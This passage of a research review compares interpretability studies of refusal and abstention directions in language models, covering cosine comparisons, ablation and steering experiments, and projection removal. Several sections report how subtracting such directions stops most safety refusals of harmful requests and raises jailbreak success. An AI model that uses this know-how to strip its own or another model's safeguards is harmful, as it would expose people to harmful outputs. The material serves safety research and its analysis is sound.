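The left side is k minus its projection on the halfway direction. The result points away from s, so whenever k and s differ, k has a positive projection on it and s has a negative one. The late timing of the divergence is more informative than these opposite signs, but a final-layer direction will usually fit late layers better than early ones. Son and colleagues addressed this by also using directions from other layers as the reference, and the divergence still appeared mostly in later layers. However, they did not rescale the differences they projected, and hidden states usually get longer towards the end of a network, which makes any divergence look larger there.

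The last layers do distinguish the two reasons for refusing, even if the plot of projections exaggerates how suddenly this happens. The words that the final-layer directions promote are more direct evidence than the plot. When Son and colleagues passed the common direction through the part of the model that scores the next word, it raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions was associated with "presently" on the knowledge side and with "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. Removing the ten attention heads that contributed most to the knowledge-specific direction also reduced the projection on it by more than removing random heads did.

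### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues looked at a wider range of reasons for declining, which they divided into eleven categories. Seven involve safety or policy, including crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. The other four are incomplete requests, indeterminate requests, unsupported requests (such as transcribing an audio file) and humanizing requests, which treat the model as a person. For each category, they took the average hidden state of 32 prompts that the model refused and subtracted the average of 32 harmless prompts that it answered.

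The directions were stable when recalculated with different prompts from the same category, with average cosines of about 0.97 to 0.99. Directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a clustering algorithm separated the seven safety categories from the other four.

The cosines between those two clusters depend heavily on where the prompts came from. All four non-safety categories come from the CoCoNot dataset, and the table compares them with safety directions from four datasets.

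| Source of the harmful prompts | Incomplete | Indeterminate | Unsupported | Humanizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| SorryBench (crime) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| CoCoNot | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Refusing harm appears nearly unrelated to declining an incomplete request in the XSTest row, but closely related to it in the CoCoNot row. This may be because the CoCoNot safety prompts differ in content from the others, but it could also be due to how Joad and colleagues computed the directions.

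### How a shared average raises cosines

CoCoNot and SorryBench have no harmless prompts of their own in this study, so Joad and colleagues subtracted the same pool of harmless WildGuardMix prompts for every category except XSTest. A direction computed from CoCoNot prompts therefore includes differences in style and subject between CoCoNot and WildGuardMix, as well as the difference between refused and answered prompts.

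Subtracting the same average twice can create overlap even between unrelated groups. Measure every group's average from a common starting point. Let a and c be the averages of two groups of refused prompts and b the average of the harmless prompts, and suppose that all three are perpendicular. The two refusal directions are a − b and c − b, and

(a − b)·(c − b) = a·c − a·b − b·c + b·b = ‖b‖²

cos = ‖b‖² / √((‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)(‖c‖² + ‖b‖²))

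If all three have the same length, the cosine is 0.5. That is the middle of the typical range in Joad and colleagues' results, although in this example the two groups of refused prompts have nothing in common. If each group had its own harmless prompts, and their averages were also perpendicular, the cosine would be zero.

The directions' high stability doesn't rule this out, because a new sample from the same harmless pool has almost the same average and so produces the same overlap.

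The size of the effect depends on how far the harmless average lies from the starting point. If the two refused groups lie equally far out and the harmless average lies a third as far, the cosine is only 0.10. Joad and colleagues happened to find 0.10 in a separate experiment comparing the direction for refused harmful prompts with the direction for wrongly refused harmless ones. Both directions subtract the average of harmless prompts that the model answered, so sharing an average does not always produce a high cosine. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports 0.41 for a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, also with a shared average. The formula would give that value if the harmless average lay 0.83 times as far out as the refused groups.

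Both groups of prompts in the experiment that gave the 0.10 figure ended in refusal, so a general refusal signal should have brought the directions closer together. Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual refusal direction reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts more than a generic refusal axis.

### Do different directions have the same effect?

Joad and colleagues report that steering along any of the eleven directions has nearly the same effect, and describe them as a single control knob. They tested this on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. When they steered Gemma by 100 units, it refused 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones across the eleven directions.

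At that strength the model refuses nearly everything, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. The differences are clear at 60 units, where pushing along the seven safety directions made the model refuse 96 to 100% of the harmless prompts, compared with 47 to 71% for the other four. According to an appendix, the directions converge on near-identical behaviour at high strength.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Joad and colleagues used an automatic classifier that agreed with human annotators on 96% of clear cases, but it also counted some requests for clarification as refusals. Pushing the model's state 100 units along the incomplete-request direction moves it only about 13 units along the WildGuardMix safety direction. That push still made the model decline around nine in ten harmless prompts, so the overlap between the two directions can't explain much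 of the effect. More likely, the model was telling users that it did not understand them.

The wording of the replies supports this. A language model sorted Gemma's steered refusals by the reason they gave, using 25 harmful prompts per direction. Steering along the unsupported and humanizing directions always produced refusals that cited Gemma's limits. For instance, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma replied that it had no body. The incomplete direction mostly led to replies that the request was unclear, and the safety directions mostly led to replies about harm. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where even the humanizing direction produced more safety refusals than any other kind.

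To find out whether the categories share parts, Joad and colleagues ranked sparse autoencoder features for each category by how much more often each feature was active on refused prompts than on answered ones. They then compared the lists of the top 1,000 features out of 16,384. Any two lists shared between 731 and 977 features, depending on the layer. They also report about 880 features common to all eleven lists at each layer, but that can't be right, since some pairs of lists share fewer than 800.

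They interpret the overlap as a reusable core of refusal features, with a tail of features for particular styles and subjects. The idea is plausible, but lists of 1,000 features are a weak test of it. Few features are active at any one token, so a list that long probably includes many whose activity hardly differs between refused and answered prompts. The shared pool of harmless prompts also affects the rankings, because a feature that is rarely active on those prompts tends to rank higher in every category that uses them.

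Gemma originally refused every prompt in the four non-safety categories. After Joad and colleagues ablated one safety-derived direction, it still refused 34 to 45% of them, compared with at most 15% of the prompts in the seven safety categories. So the safety direction contributes to refusals that don't involve harm, but those refusals also have other causes.

Removing the direction for any single category stopped at most 14% of refusals across all categories in Gemma, while removing one computed from a mixture of categories stopped 81%. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared core. However, removing a direction computed from a different selection of prompts from WildGuardMix alone stopped 76%, compared with 2% for the standard WildGuardMix direction. Mixing categories is therefore not necessary to stop most refusals, and the choice of prompts within one dataset can greatly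 change a direction's effect.

Joad and colleagues also checked whether the directions only reflect the topics of the prompts. Each category covered many subjects, so no single subject defines a direction. They then had a language model rewrite the prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, and steered with directions computed from the rewritten prompts. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals on those grounds from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three of the other five rewrites changed the count by 4 to 7 as intended, and two did not. The reason for refusing clearly contributes to these directions, but the evidence that it is the main influence on them is weak.

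### Why the cosines disagree

The studies differ in several choices at once, and most of those choices push the cosine in a predictable direction.

| Study | Each refused prompt has a matched control | Both kinds of refusal cover the same topics | Only prompts the model refused | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itai and colleagues | Yes | No | No | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | No | No | No | 0.25 to 0.68 |
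| Joad and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Typically 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Son and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.70 to 0.79 |

Itai and colleagues ask ordinary trivia questions about invented names, but Son and colleagues' knowledge prompts cover the same sensitive topics as their safety prompts, including surveillance, malware, weapons and self-harm. A request for Zane Carter's phone number looks like a request for a private person's number unless the model recognizes him as a character in a novel. Son and colleagues checked that the models refused these prompts but not which reason they gave, so some of the "knowledge" refusals may have been safety refusals. Both controls in the phone-number example also replace a named person with an institution, so both directions partly point from institutions to people.

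Matching can therefore lower or raise the cosine between the two directions. It tends to lower the cosine by removing differences between a refused prompt and its control. But when the two kinds of refusal also share a template and a topic, any differences that remain are likely to be the same for both kinds, which tends to raise the cosine.

**Prompts filtered for refusal.** If researchers keep only the prompts that the model refused, both directions contain the full difference between declining and answering. The refusal and uncertainty directions in the earlier example had a cosine of 0.36 only because each had a declining component of 0.6. If the model declines only half of the unanswerable questions, that component of the uncertainty direction drops to 0.3, and the cosine falls to 0.21. Qwen3-4B declined all of Itai and colleagues' harmful prompts but not all of their questions about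 invented names, so a similar effect may have lowered their figure.

The choice of layer can affect these comparisons. Son and colleagues chose the layer where the cosine was highest, which can only raise the result, though the effect is probably modest because their cosines stayed high in later layers. Itai and colleagues compared a knowledge direction from layer 19 with a harm direction from layer 17. Directions can rotate between layers, so this mismatch could affect their result. Aaliyan's mean could hide some high values.

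**The method of estimation.** Lim and colleagues combined three abstention directions into one by finding the axis they share most, which in their data is almost the same as the average. An average of directions can lie closer to the safety-refusal direction than any of its parts. If three directions of length 1 each have a cosine of x with the safety-refusal direction and p with one another, their average has a cosine of

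3x / √(3 + 6p)

Lim and colleagues found values of p between 0.24 and 0.57, which make this 18 to 42% higher than x. Their results therefore aren't directly comparable with those for a single kind of abstention.

In Gemma-3-12B, two studies with very different prompts both found cosines of around 0.7 between the directions for not knowing and for refusing harm. This could reflect a strong link between the two kinds of refusal, or a few axes along which all of Gemma's hidden states vary widely. When Du and Hu removed such axes from other models, the cosine between the directions for impossible problems and for harm fell from an average of 0.24 to below 0.1. Removing them from Gemma would be a useful check on its results.

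No study has changed just one of these choices while keeping the model and everything else fixed. Itai and colleagues are best placed to do this, since they built directions for the same model from both matched and unmatched prompts.

### A yardstick within each study

A cosine is easier to judge against others from the same study, which share its model and most of its method. Itai and colleagues found a cosine of 0.19 between their directions for missing knowledge and harm, and 0.16 between those for missing knowledge and ambiguous questions. In Lim and colleagues' data, the directions for three kinds of abstention had cosines of 0.24 to 0.57 with one another, and their combined direction had cosines of 0.25 to 0.68 with safety refusal. Within CoCoNot, Joad and colleagues' four non-safety directions had cosines of 0.46 to 0.80 with one another and 0.55 to 0.72 with the safety direction.

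By cosine similarity, the direction for refusing harm is not clearly further from the directions for the various kinds of abstention than those are from one another. Itai and colleagues found that ambiguous and clear questions were poorly separated in the hidden states, which makes the ambiguity direction less reliable, and Lim and colleagues' averaging favours the safety comparison. Even so, the cosines give little support to the idea that the abstention directions all lie close together and apart from safety refusal.

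## Does steering abstention change safety refusal, and the reverse?

Cosines between directions aren't enough to tell whether a change in abstention will also change safety refusal. Three studies from 2026 changed one behaviour and measured the other. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan weakened safety refusal, and abstention persisted. When Lim and colleagues weakened abstention, safety refusal broke down. Itai and colleagues found that missing knowledge and harm affected each other, but they found no effect of ambiguity on harm.

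### Removing the safety-refusal direction

Aaliyan's main experiment is a cross-ablation in Llama-3.1-8B, which finds one difference-in-means direction for safety refusal and another for abstention, then ablates one to test whether the other behaviour is impaired. The most effective ablation of the safety direction reduced refusal of harmful requests from 98% to 16%, while abstention on questions beyond the model's knowledge rose from 82% to 88%.

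The 95% confidence interval for the change in abstention includes zero, so the rise may be noise. The result rules out a collapse of abstention, but probably not a small drop. All four rates are multiples of 2%, which is what 50 prompts of each kind would give. With 50 prompts, and treating the two measurements as independent, the standard error of the change would be

√(0.82 × 0.18/50 + 0.88 × 0.12/50) ≈ 0.07

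and the interval would run from about −8 to +20 points.

Aaliyan's cross-ablation experiment is good evidence about how removing safety refusal affects abstention, but weak evidence about the reverse. Ablating the abstention direction only weakly affected abstention, even though a linear probe separated held-out prompts perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show whether changing abstention would also change safety refusal.

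The survival of abstention is consistent with the low cosine between the two directions, which did not exceed 0.183 at any of Llama's layers. Ablating one direction therefore hardly changes the component along the other. At the layers that worked best for safety, Aaliyan found cosines of −0.039 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma-2-9B. Compressing Llama's weights to four bits barely rotated either direction, so the low cosines don't depend on numerical precision.

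### Pushing on ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm

Itai and colleagues built directions for missing knowledge, harm and ambiguity from matched pairs of prompts. In one ambiguity pair, the question "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" has more than one answer because several films have that title, and inserting "2006" leaves only one.

They tested the directions on 128 more pairs of each type, mainly in Qwen3-4B. They sampled three replies to each prompt, and a larger language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. This gives two abstention rates for each type, one for prompts the model should decline and one for their answerable partners.

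Within each type, adding a direction made the model decline more of the answerable prompts, and subtracting it made the model decline fewer of the prompts it should decline, as expected. Turning off the model's written reasoning made little difference. Across layers, these effects with and without reasoning had average correlations of 0.94 and 0.93 for the two decline rates.

Steering along the missing-knowledge direction also changed behaviour on ambiguous and harmful prompts, and steering along the harm direction also changed behaviour on missing-knowledge and ambiguous prompts. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed abstention on questions about invented names but did not change refusals of harmful requests.

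Cosine is symmetric, so it can't by itself explain why steering along the harm direction affects ambiguity but not the reverse. The asymmetry might arise because Itai and colleagues used pushes of the same length for harm, ambiguity and missing knowledge, although in Qwen3-4B's middle and later layers, harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart than the two groups do for ambiguity or missing knowledge. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are 60 units apart along the harm direction, ambiguous and clear ones are 15 units apart along the ambiguity direction, and the cosine between the directions is 0.09. A push of 100 units along either direction then moves the state 9 units along the other. That is 60% of the gap between ambiguous and clear prompts, but only 15% of the gap between harmful and harmless ones.

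The baseline refusal rate could add to the asymmetry. Qwen3-4B refused every harmful prompt without steering, so most of those prompts may be well past its threshold for refusing. Weak steering could then reduce the refusal signal considerably without changing any reply.

### When subtracting harm produces an invented actress

One of Itai and colleagues' test questions asks who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, which has no such character. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall anyone of that name, and its answer expressed uncertainty. After the researchers subtracted the harm direction, the model described Susie Trenton in its reasoning as one of the main characters and named an actress, who is also fictional.

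If the direction encodes only harm, it is hard to explain why subtracting it made the model answer a harmless question it had declined. A more natural explanation is that the direction also includes a component for declining, because every harmful prompt in the data led to a refusal. Subtracting the direction would then push the model towards answering, whatever had caused it to decline. The subtraction may also have moved the hidden state past where ordinary harmless prompts lie, into a region where the model is unusually likely to answer.

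Subtracting the ambiguity direction produced a similar case. When asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country, the unsteered model said that Pineworth wasn't real. The steered model credited the anthem to the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson.

These are single examples, but Itai and colleagues also saw the harm direction's effect in the abstention rates. The judge recorded only whether the model abstained, not whether its answer was correct. This matters little for questions about invented names, where any direct answer is false, but more for harmful prompts, where a reply that isn't a refusal could still be useless or harmless.

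### One direction from three benign datasets

Lim and colleagues started from questions with no harmful content. They used singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main axes of a set of vectors, to combine their directions for missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and false premises.

The method first scales each direction to length 1, so that no dataset counts for more because its groups lie further apart. Call the scaled directions u₁, u₂ and u₃. The shared direction is the vector v of length 1 that makes

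(u₁·v)² + (u₂·v)² + (u₃·v)²

as large as possible. Reversing v doesn't change this sum, so Lim and colleagues chose the sign that points from answerable to unanswerable on average. Since the squared lengths of the three directions add up to 3, dividing the maximum by 3 gives the share of the total that lies along v. This share was 0.55 to 0.67 in their three main models.

More than half sounds like a lot for one axis, but the share can't be lower than a third. Choosing v = u₁ already makes the first term 1, and 1/3 is what three perpendicular directions give. If every pair of directions has the same cosine p, then

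share = (1 + 2p)/3

A share of 0.55 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.33 between the three directions, and a share of 0.67 to about 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The directions are far more similar than three random ones would be, though some of the similarity could come from formatting the prompts share.

A decomposition returns a leading axis for any set of vectors, even unrelated ones. Lim and colleagues acknowledge this and base their case for a shared signal on the effects of steering with that axis.

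### Adding the shared direction

The researchers selected answerable questions on which the unsteered model did not abstain. Adding the direction made the models abstain on 78 to 100% of these, depending on the model and dataset. On TriviaQA, which was not used to build the direction, they abstained on 88 to 93%. Adding a random direction of the same size never made them abstain on more than 13%.

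"Abstentions" here include replies that reject the question's premise and then answer anyway. This matters most for Qwen3.5-9B, where the judge counted 88% of replies as abstentions but only 28% gave no answer at all. Nearly all the replies that counted as abstentions but still gave an answer rejected a premise. The share of replies that gave no answer was 97% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for Gemma-3-12B.

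When the researchers added the abstention direction, the models mostly explained their abstentions by saying they didn't know. Asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama replied that there was no record of any such person. When the researchers instead added the safety-refusal direction at the same strength, it replied, "I can't provide information on that." Across the three models, 87 to 96% of valid replies under the abstention direction cited ignorance or a faulty question, and at most 9% sounded like safety refusals. Under the safety-refusal direction, 96 to 100% of valid replies sounded like safety refusals.

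The last figure is probably too high. Lim and colleagues classified the replies with word lists, and the safety list includes phrases such as "I can't answer" and "I'm sorry", which give no reason. Llama's reply about Cleopatra would count as a safety refusal although it doesn't mention harm. But because the classifier checks the safety list first, the low safety share under the abstention direction is more convincing.

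### Subtracting it from harmful requests

On unanswerable questions that the unsteered models had all declined, subtracting the direction reduced the abstention rate from 100% to between 7 and 22% across five models, pooled over the three datasets. Random pushes reduced it to between 58 and 82%, a larger effect than they had on answerable questions. This is partly because the questions were selected for having been declined, so the rate started at 100% and any disturbance could only lower it.

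Lim and colleagues then subtracted the same direction while the models processed 100 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of replies that were coherent and did not refuse. For the two columns headed "overlap removed", the researchers first removed each direction's component along the other direction.

| Model | No steering | Abstention direction subtracted | Same, overlap removed | Safety-refusal direction subtracted | Same, overlap removed | Random push |
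|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 88 | 87 | 84 | 65 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 72 | 40 | 98 | 54 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4 | 100 | 42 | 76 | 24 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 97 | 64 | 83 | 61 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 89 | 43 | 96 | 79 | 3 |

A direction built entirely from benign questions stopped most safety refusals in all five models. In three of them, it stopped more than the safety-refusal direction did. Lim and colleagues chose the steering strength for its effect on abstention, so this ranking might change at other strengths.

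A reply that doesn't refuse isn't always harmful. An automatic classifier judged 84% of the replies harmful in Llama and 94% in Gemma-3, but only 36% in Qwen3.5, which often recast the request as something benign. In a blind check of 200 replies, the classifier and human annotators agreed on 95% of refusals and 94% of harmfulness labels, so misclassification can't explain effects this large.

The Llama result is the most surprising. Subtracting the abstention direction stopped about the same share of refusals as subtracting the safety-refusal direction, even though it moves the state only a quarter as far along the safety-refusal direction, because the two directions have a cosine of 0.25.

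### Projection removal

The columns with the overlap removed test how much of the effect comes from the angle between the two directions. Let â be the abstention direction and r̂ the safety-refusal direction, both of length 1, with cosine c. Projection removal takes away the part of â that lies along r̂ and rescales the rest:

v = (â − c·r̂) / √(1 − c²)

The new direction, v, is exactly perpendicular to r̂. If abstention steering broke refusals only by moving the state along r̂, steering with v should leave them intact.

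Removing the overlap made no detectable difference in Llama, where the share of replies that did not refuse was 88% before removal and 87% after. In the other four models, that share fell by 32 to 58 percentage points but stayed at 40% or more. The overlap therefore contributes to the effect in most of the models but does not fully explain it in any of them.

The drop from 100% to 42% is hard to interpret because rescaling changes the push. In Gemma-3, where the cosine is 0.68, rescaling makes the push along the perpendicular part 36% stronger, but the new push moves the state 27% less far along the abstention direction. The drop could therefore come from losing the overlap with refusal, from the weaker push along the abstention direction, or from both. A useful control would remove an irrelevant direction that also has a cosine of 0.68 with the abstention direction.

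### Why the effect survives

Removing a projection doesn't necessarily remove what two directions have in common. In the earlier example, the refusal direction was 0.8·harm + 0.6·declining. If the abstention direction is 0.8·not knowing + 0.6·declining, projection removal followed by rescaling turns it into

0.86·not knowing + 0.41·declining − 0.31·harm

This vector is perpendicular to the refusal direction but keeps about two thirds of the original component that makes the model decline. Subtracting it makes the model less likely to decline, but also makes the model represent the request as more harmful. If refusal in later layers depends only on the component for declining, much of the effect remains. The effect might not shrink at all if the original steering was stronger than necessary, which could be what happened in Llama.

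So the surviving effect doesn't require any unusual link between abstention and refusal. A safety-refusal direction that mixes harm with declining would be enough.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, faced the same problem with directions for other behaviours, such as sycophancy and self-awareness. Removing the refusal component from these directions reduced their average effect on jailbreak success by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, so that a direction perpendicular to one still overlaps with others, or that later layers may recreate the removed component. Representational independence rules out this second kind of interaction.

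They also found that in five of six models, a direction's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect on one type of jailbreak very well, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95. Yet removing the overlap with the refusal direction did not remove most of the effect. The refusal direction is probably a good marker of the effect but not its complete cause. A steering direction that opposes it probably also opposes other refusal directions, which remain after the removal.

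Lim and colleagues found that the cosine was a poor predictor of the size of the drop across models. The cosines are similar in Gemma-2-9B (0.30) and Tulu-3 (0.32), which was trained from the same base as their Llama model, but removing the overlap lowered the non-refusal rate by 46 points in Gemma-2 and by 12 in Tulu-3. This doesn't conflict with the findings of Li and colleagues, who compared different directions within one model. Between models, the same angle can have a larger or smaller effect depending on how later layers use it.

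Removing a better-chosen direction can preserve much more of the model's safety. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) trained the direction to be removed. The training rewards refusals of harmful prompts and limits how much the removal can weaken the intended steering effect or increase refusals of harmless prompts. The table shows the average percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded while they steered the model for corrigibility, power-seeking or self-awareness.

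| Model | No steering | Steering | Steering, refusal direction removed | Steering, trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

A single direction was therefore enough to undo nearly all the damage, but it was not the standard refusal direction. In the two Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often with the edited vectors than with no steering. Li and Kasneci did not steer abstention. Steering that suppresses abstention might be harder to repair, because it has to change how readily a model declines, whereas steering for power-seeking can work without doing so.

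### What one random direction can show

Lim and colleagues compared their shared direction with one random direction per model. Steering along the random directions left refusals of harmful prompts close to the unsteered level in all five models, which is good evidence that the size of the push alone isn't enough to break refusal.

However, testing one random direction per model doesn't show how much random directions vary. If one random direction in ten would break many refusals in any given model, five independent draws, one for each model, would still miss all such directions with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. In Hermes-3, another relative of their Llama model, Lim and colleagues' random push raised the non-refusal rate from 2% to 23%. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that random steering can raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

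None of this changes the main result, because rates of 72 to 100% are far above those from the random pushes. It matters more for smaller effects, such as the 40% that remained in Qwen3.5 after projection removal. That is well above the 1% from its random direction, but testing twenty random directions would show how unusual it is.

Random directions are also a weak control, because they rarely line up with the main axes along which a model's hidden states vary. If subtracting a direction for formal writing or mathematics also broke refusals, the effect would have little to do with abstention. This is a real possibility, since Li and colleagues found that steering for behaviours unrelated to refusal changed jailbreak success by as much as 57 points. Without a jailbreak prompt, though, the changes were typically below 15 points, much smaller than the effects Lim and colleagues found. The two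 studies used different models and steering strengths, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Abstention, or withholding in general?

Adding the shared direction increases abstention even on prompts that require neither knowledge nor evidence. When Lim and colleagues added it on 50 short conversational openers, the abstention rate rose from 8–14% to 64–90%. Llama normally gave a friendly reply to "Hey man, what's up?", but under steering it objected that there was no prior conversation or context. Lim and colleagues suggest that the direction captures a broader tendency to withhold answers, not only a lack of knowledge or evidence. Its effect on harmful requests is consistent with this.

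Steering with the abstention and safety-refusal directions produced different excuses on the same trivia questions, which suggests that the abstention direction also captures something about ignorance. If it only promoted withholding, the reason would have to come from the prompt, and the excuses should have been similar. The simplest explanation of both results is that each direction promotes declining and supplies a reason for it. This fits Joad and colleagues' steering results too, in which different directions raised refusal similarly but changed the stated reason.

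The part of the direction that promotes declining could have come from the data. Lim and colleagues built their direction from all the labelled questions, including unanswerable ones that the models declined. They also chose the layer where the three separate directions caused the most abstention. Both choices favour a direction that promotes declining, as Lavi and colleagues' selection rule does.

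A signal that a question has no answer can have little effect on refusal wording. In 47 of the 48 steering conditions where Du and Hu could measure a change, their direction for impossible problems raised the rate of phrases such as "I cannot" by at most 5 points more than a random direction did, and in the other by 6. They did not test whether subtracting their direction weakens safety refusal. If subtracting it left refusals intact, that would be strong evidence that the risk to safety refusal comes from the part of an abstention direction that makes the model decline, rather than from its information about answerability.

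That result would also let a developer make a model less likely to treat questions as unanswerable without making it less likely to refuse. With the directions that Lim and colleagues used, suppressing one behaviour also suppressed the other.

### Reconciling the three studies

Aaliyan and Lim et al. both tested Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference between models can't explain why one found separation and the other found a strong effect. But the two studies tested opposite directions of influence between abstention and safety refusal.

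| Study | Behaviour that the researchers changed | Method | Effect on the other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Safety refusal | Ablation | Abstention went from 82 to 88% |
| Lim and colleagues | Abstention | Subtraction | Non-refusal of harmful requests rose to 72–100% |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm, one at a time | Addition and subtraction | Missing knowledge and harm affected each other; ambiguity did not affect harm |

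Both results can hold in the same model. Suppose the model declines whenever the sum of a harm signal, an ignorance signal and a general readiness to decline exceeds a threshold. Removing the harm signal stops safety refusals but doesn't affect abstention, because that signal plays no part in declining questions about unknown facts. Lowering the general readiness to decline weakens both behaviours. Aaliyan's ablation would then have removed mostly the harm signal, while Lim and colleagues' steering would have lowered mostly the general readiness to decline.

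Ablation is also gentler than subtraction. Suppose a hidden state lies 4 units along the abstention direction, which has a cosine of 0.25 with the safety-refusal direction. Ablation lowers the refusal component by 1 unit, while subtracting 20 units lowers it by 5. Ablation sets the projection to zero, but subtraction can move the state well past anything an ordinary prompt produces. Subtraction can therefore break a behaviour that doesn't normally depend on the direction, so Lim and colleagues' results alone don't show that safety refusal normally relies on the abstention signal.

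Itai and colleagues' results support this explanation in part. They subtracted the harm direction, whereas Aaliyan ablated it, and abstention on invented names fell. But they used Qwen3-4B, and the cosine between their two directions was 0.19, slightly above the highest value Aaliyan found at any layer of Llama. Ablation can also reduce other refusals. When Joad and colleagues ablated a safety-derived direction in Gemma-2-9B, the model stopped declining more than half of the prompts in four categories unrelated to harm.

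The asymmetry in Son and colleagues' probes runs the other way, but a probe's accuracy doesn't show what steering will do, so the probes don't establish that steering safety disturbs abstention more than the reverse. Itai and colleagues note that Son and colleagues' steering experiments only added directions, on prompts the model would otherwise answer, so they did not test whether weakening one kind of refusal weakens the other.

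Subtracting Aaliyan's safety direction from Llama's states on unanswerable questions would help distinguish the two explanations. If abstention stayed at about 82%, the asymmetry would be in the model, and abstention could work without the safety signal. If abstention fell sharply, much of the apparent disagreement would come from the difference between ablation and subtraction.

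## Does steering a correctness or uncertainty signal change whether the model declines?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that "I don't know" replies score at the low end of the correctness direction, so pushing a model towards that end might make it decline more often. In the most direct test so far, Kazei found no such effect in a small model. Directions closer to the wording of the reply had much larger effects. Aaliyan, Itai, Lim and their colleagues did not steer along an uncertainty probe's direction.

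### Telling refusals from wrong answers

Many question sets combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends. A probe can then predict errors just by detecting recent dates. To prevent this, Kazei built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. It contains 143 well-known facts from before the cutoff, 488 questions about later events, and 153 obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor in 1968.

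Qwen3-1.7B answered 30% of the questions correctly, refused 19% and got 51% wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff.

Kazei trained one probe to predict whether an answer would be correct and another to tell upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers. For comparison, Kazei trained four classifiers on features of the question alone, such as its words, length, subject and category. The table shows each probe's accuracy, followed by its lead in percentage points over the best of those classifiers.

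| Model | Refusals among later-event questions it failed to answer correctly | Correct or not | Refusal or wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.4% | 82.4% (+2.4) | 89.4% (+7.4) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.2% | 89.7% (+1.7) | 83.9% (+16.3) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 94.3% (+2.4) | 95.8% (+2.2) |

In Qwen and Gemma, the hidden state adds much more information about whether the model refuses than about whether it is correct. The small lead for Llama's refusal probe is less informative, because Llama refused nearly every later-event question it could not answer, and the question's text already predicts those refusals well.

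The result for Qwen depends on who grades the answers. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, and a stricter grader with web search agreed with 87% of Qwen's labels. With the stricter labels, the refusal probe's lead over a word-frequency classifier fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's lead rose from 6.0 to 9.8.

On the trivia sets PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's correctness probe outperformed the text classifiers by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B's probe. Most of Llama's lead remained when Kazei excluded refusals (20.8 and 17.7 points), so the probe was not just detecting that the model would decline. The probe for the larger Qwen3-4B led by only 5.8 points on PopQA, so model size does not explain the difference. Kazei suggests that it comes from Llama's training, which included teaching the model to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong.

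### Pushing towards refusal

Kazei then pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state along the refusal probe's direction at the last prompt token, after the final layer. The table shows the results for 30 questions the model had answered wrongly and 30 it had answered correctly.

| Length of the push relative to the hidden state | Wrong answers that now open like a refusal | Wrong answers that become refusals | Correct answers that stay correct |
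|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% | 57% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% | 53% |

Doubling the steering strength from 0.9 to 1.8 produced no more refusals, because nearly every reply at 0.9 already opened like a refusal. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), the unsteered model named Luis Llosa. At a strength of 0.9, it began with "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez.

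Forcing the model to begin with "No" instead of "As" led to refusals 27% of the time, close to the 30% from steering. Steering therefore seems to work by determining the first word, after which the unsteered model writes the rest. Steering throughout the reply might produce more refusals, but Kazei left that test for later work.

In Gemma, pushes 0.3 and 0.9 times as long as the hidden state turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, respectively, compared with 3 to 20% for two random directions. A push about six times as long as the hidden state turned 87% into refusals, but large pushes also made some replies start with garbled words. The Llama test is inconclusive because the model gave only 12 wrong answers to questions about later events, and every push was more than twice as long as its hidden state.

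### Six estimates of one refusal direction

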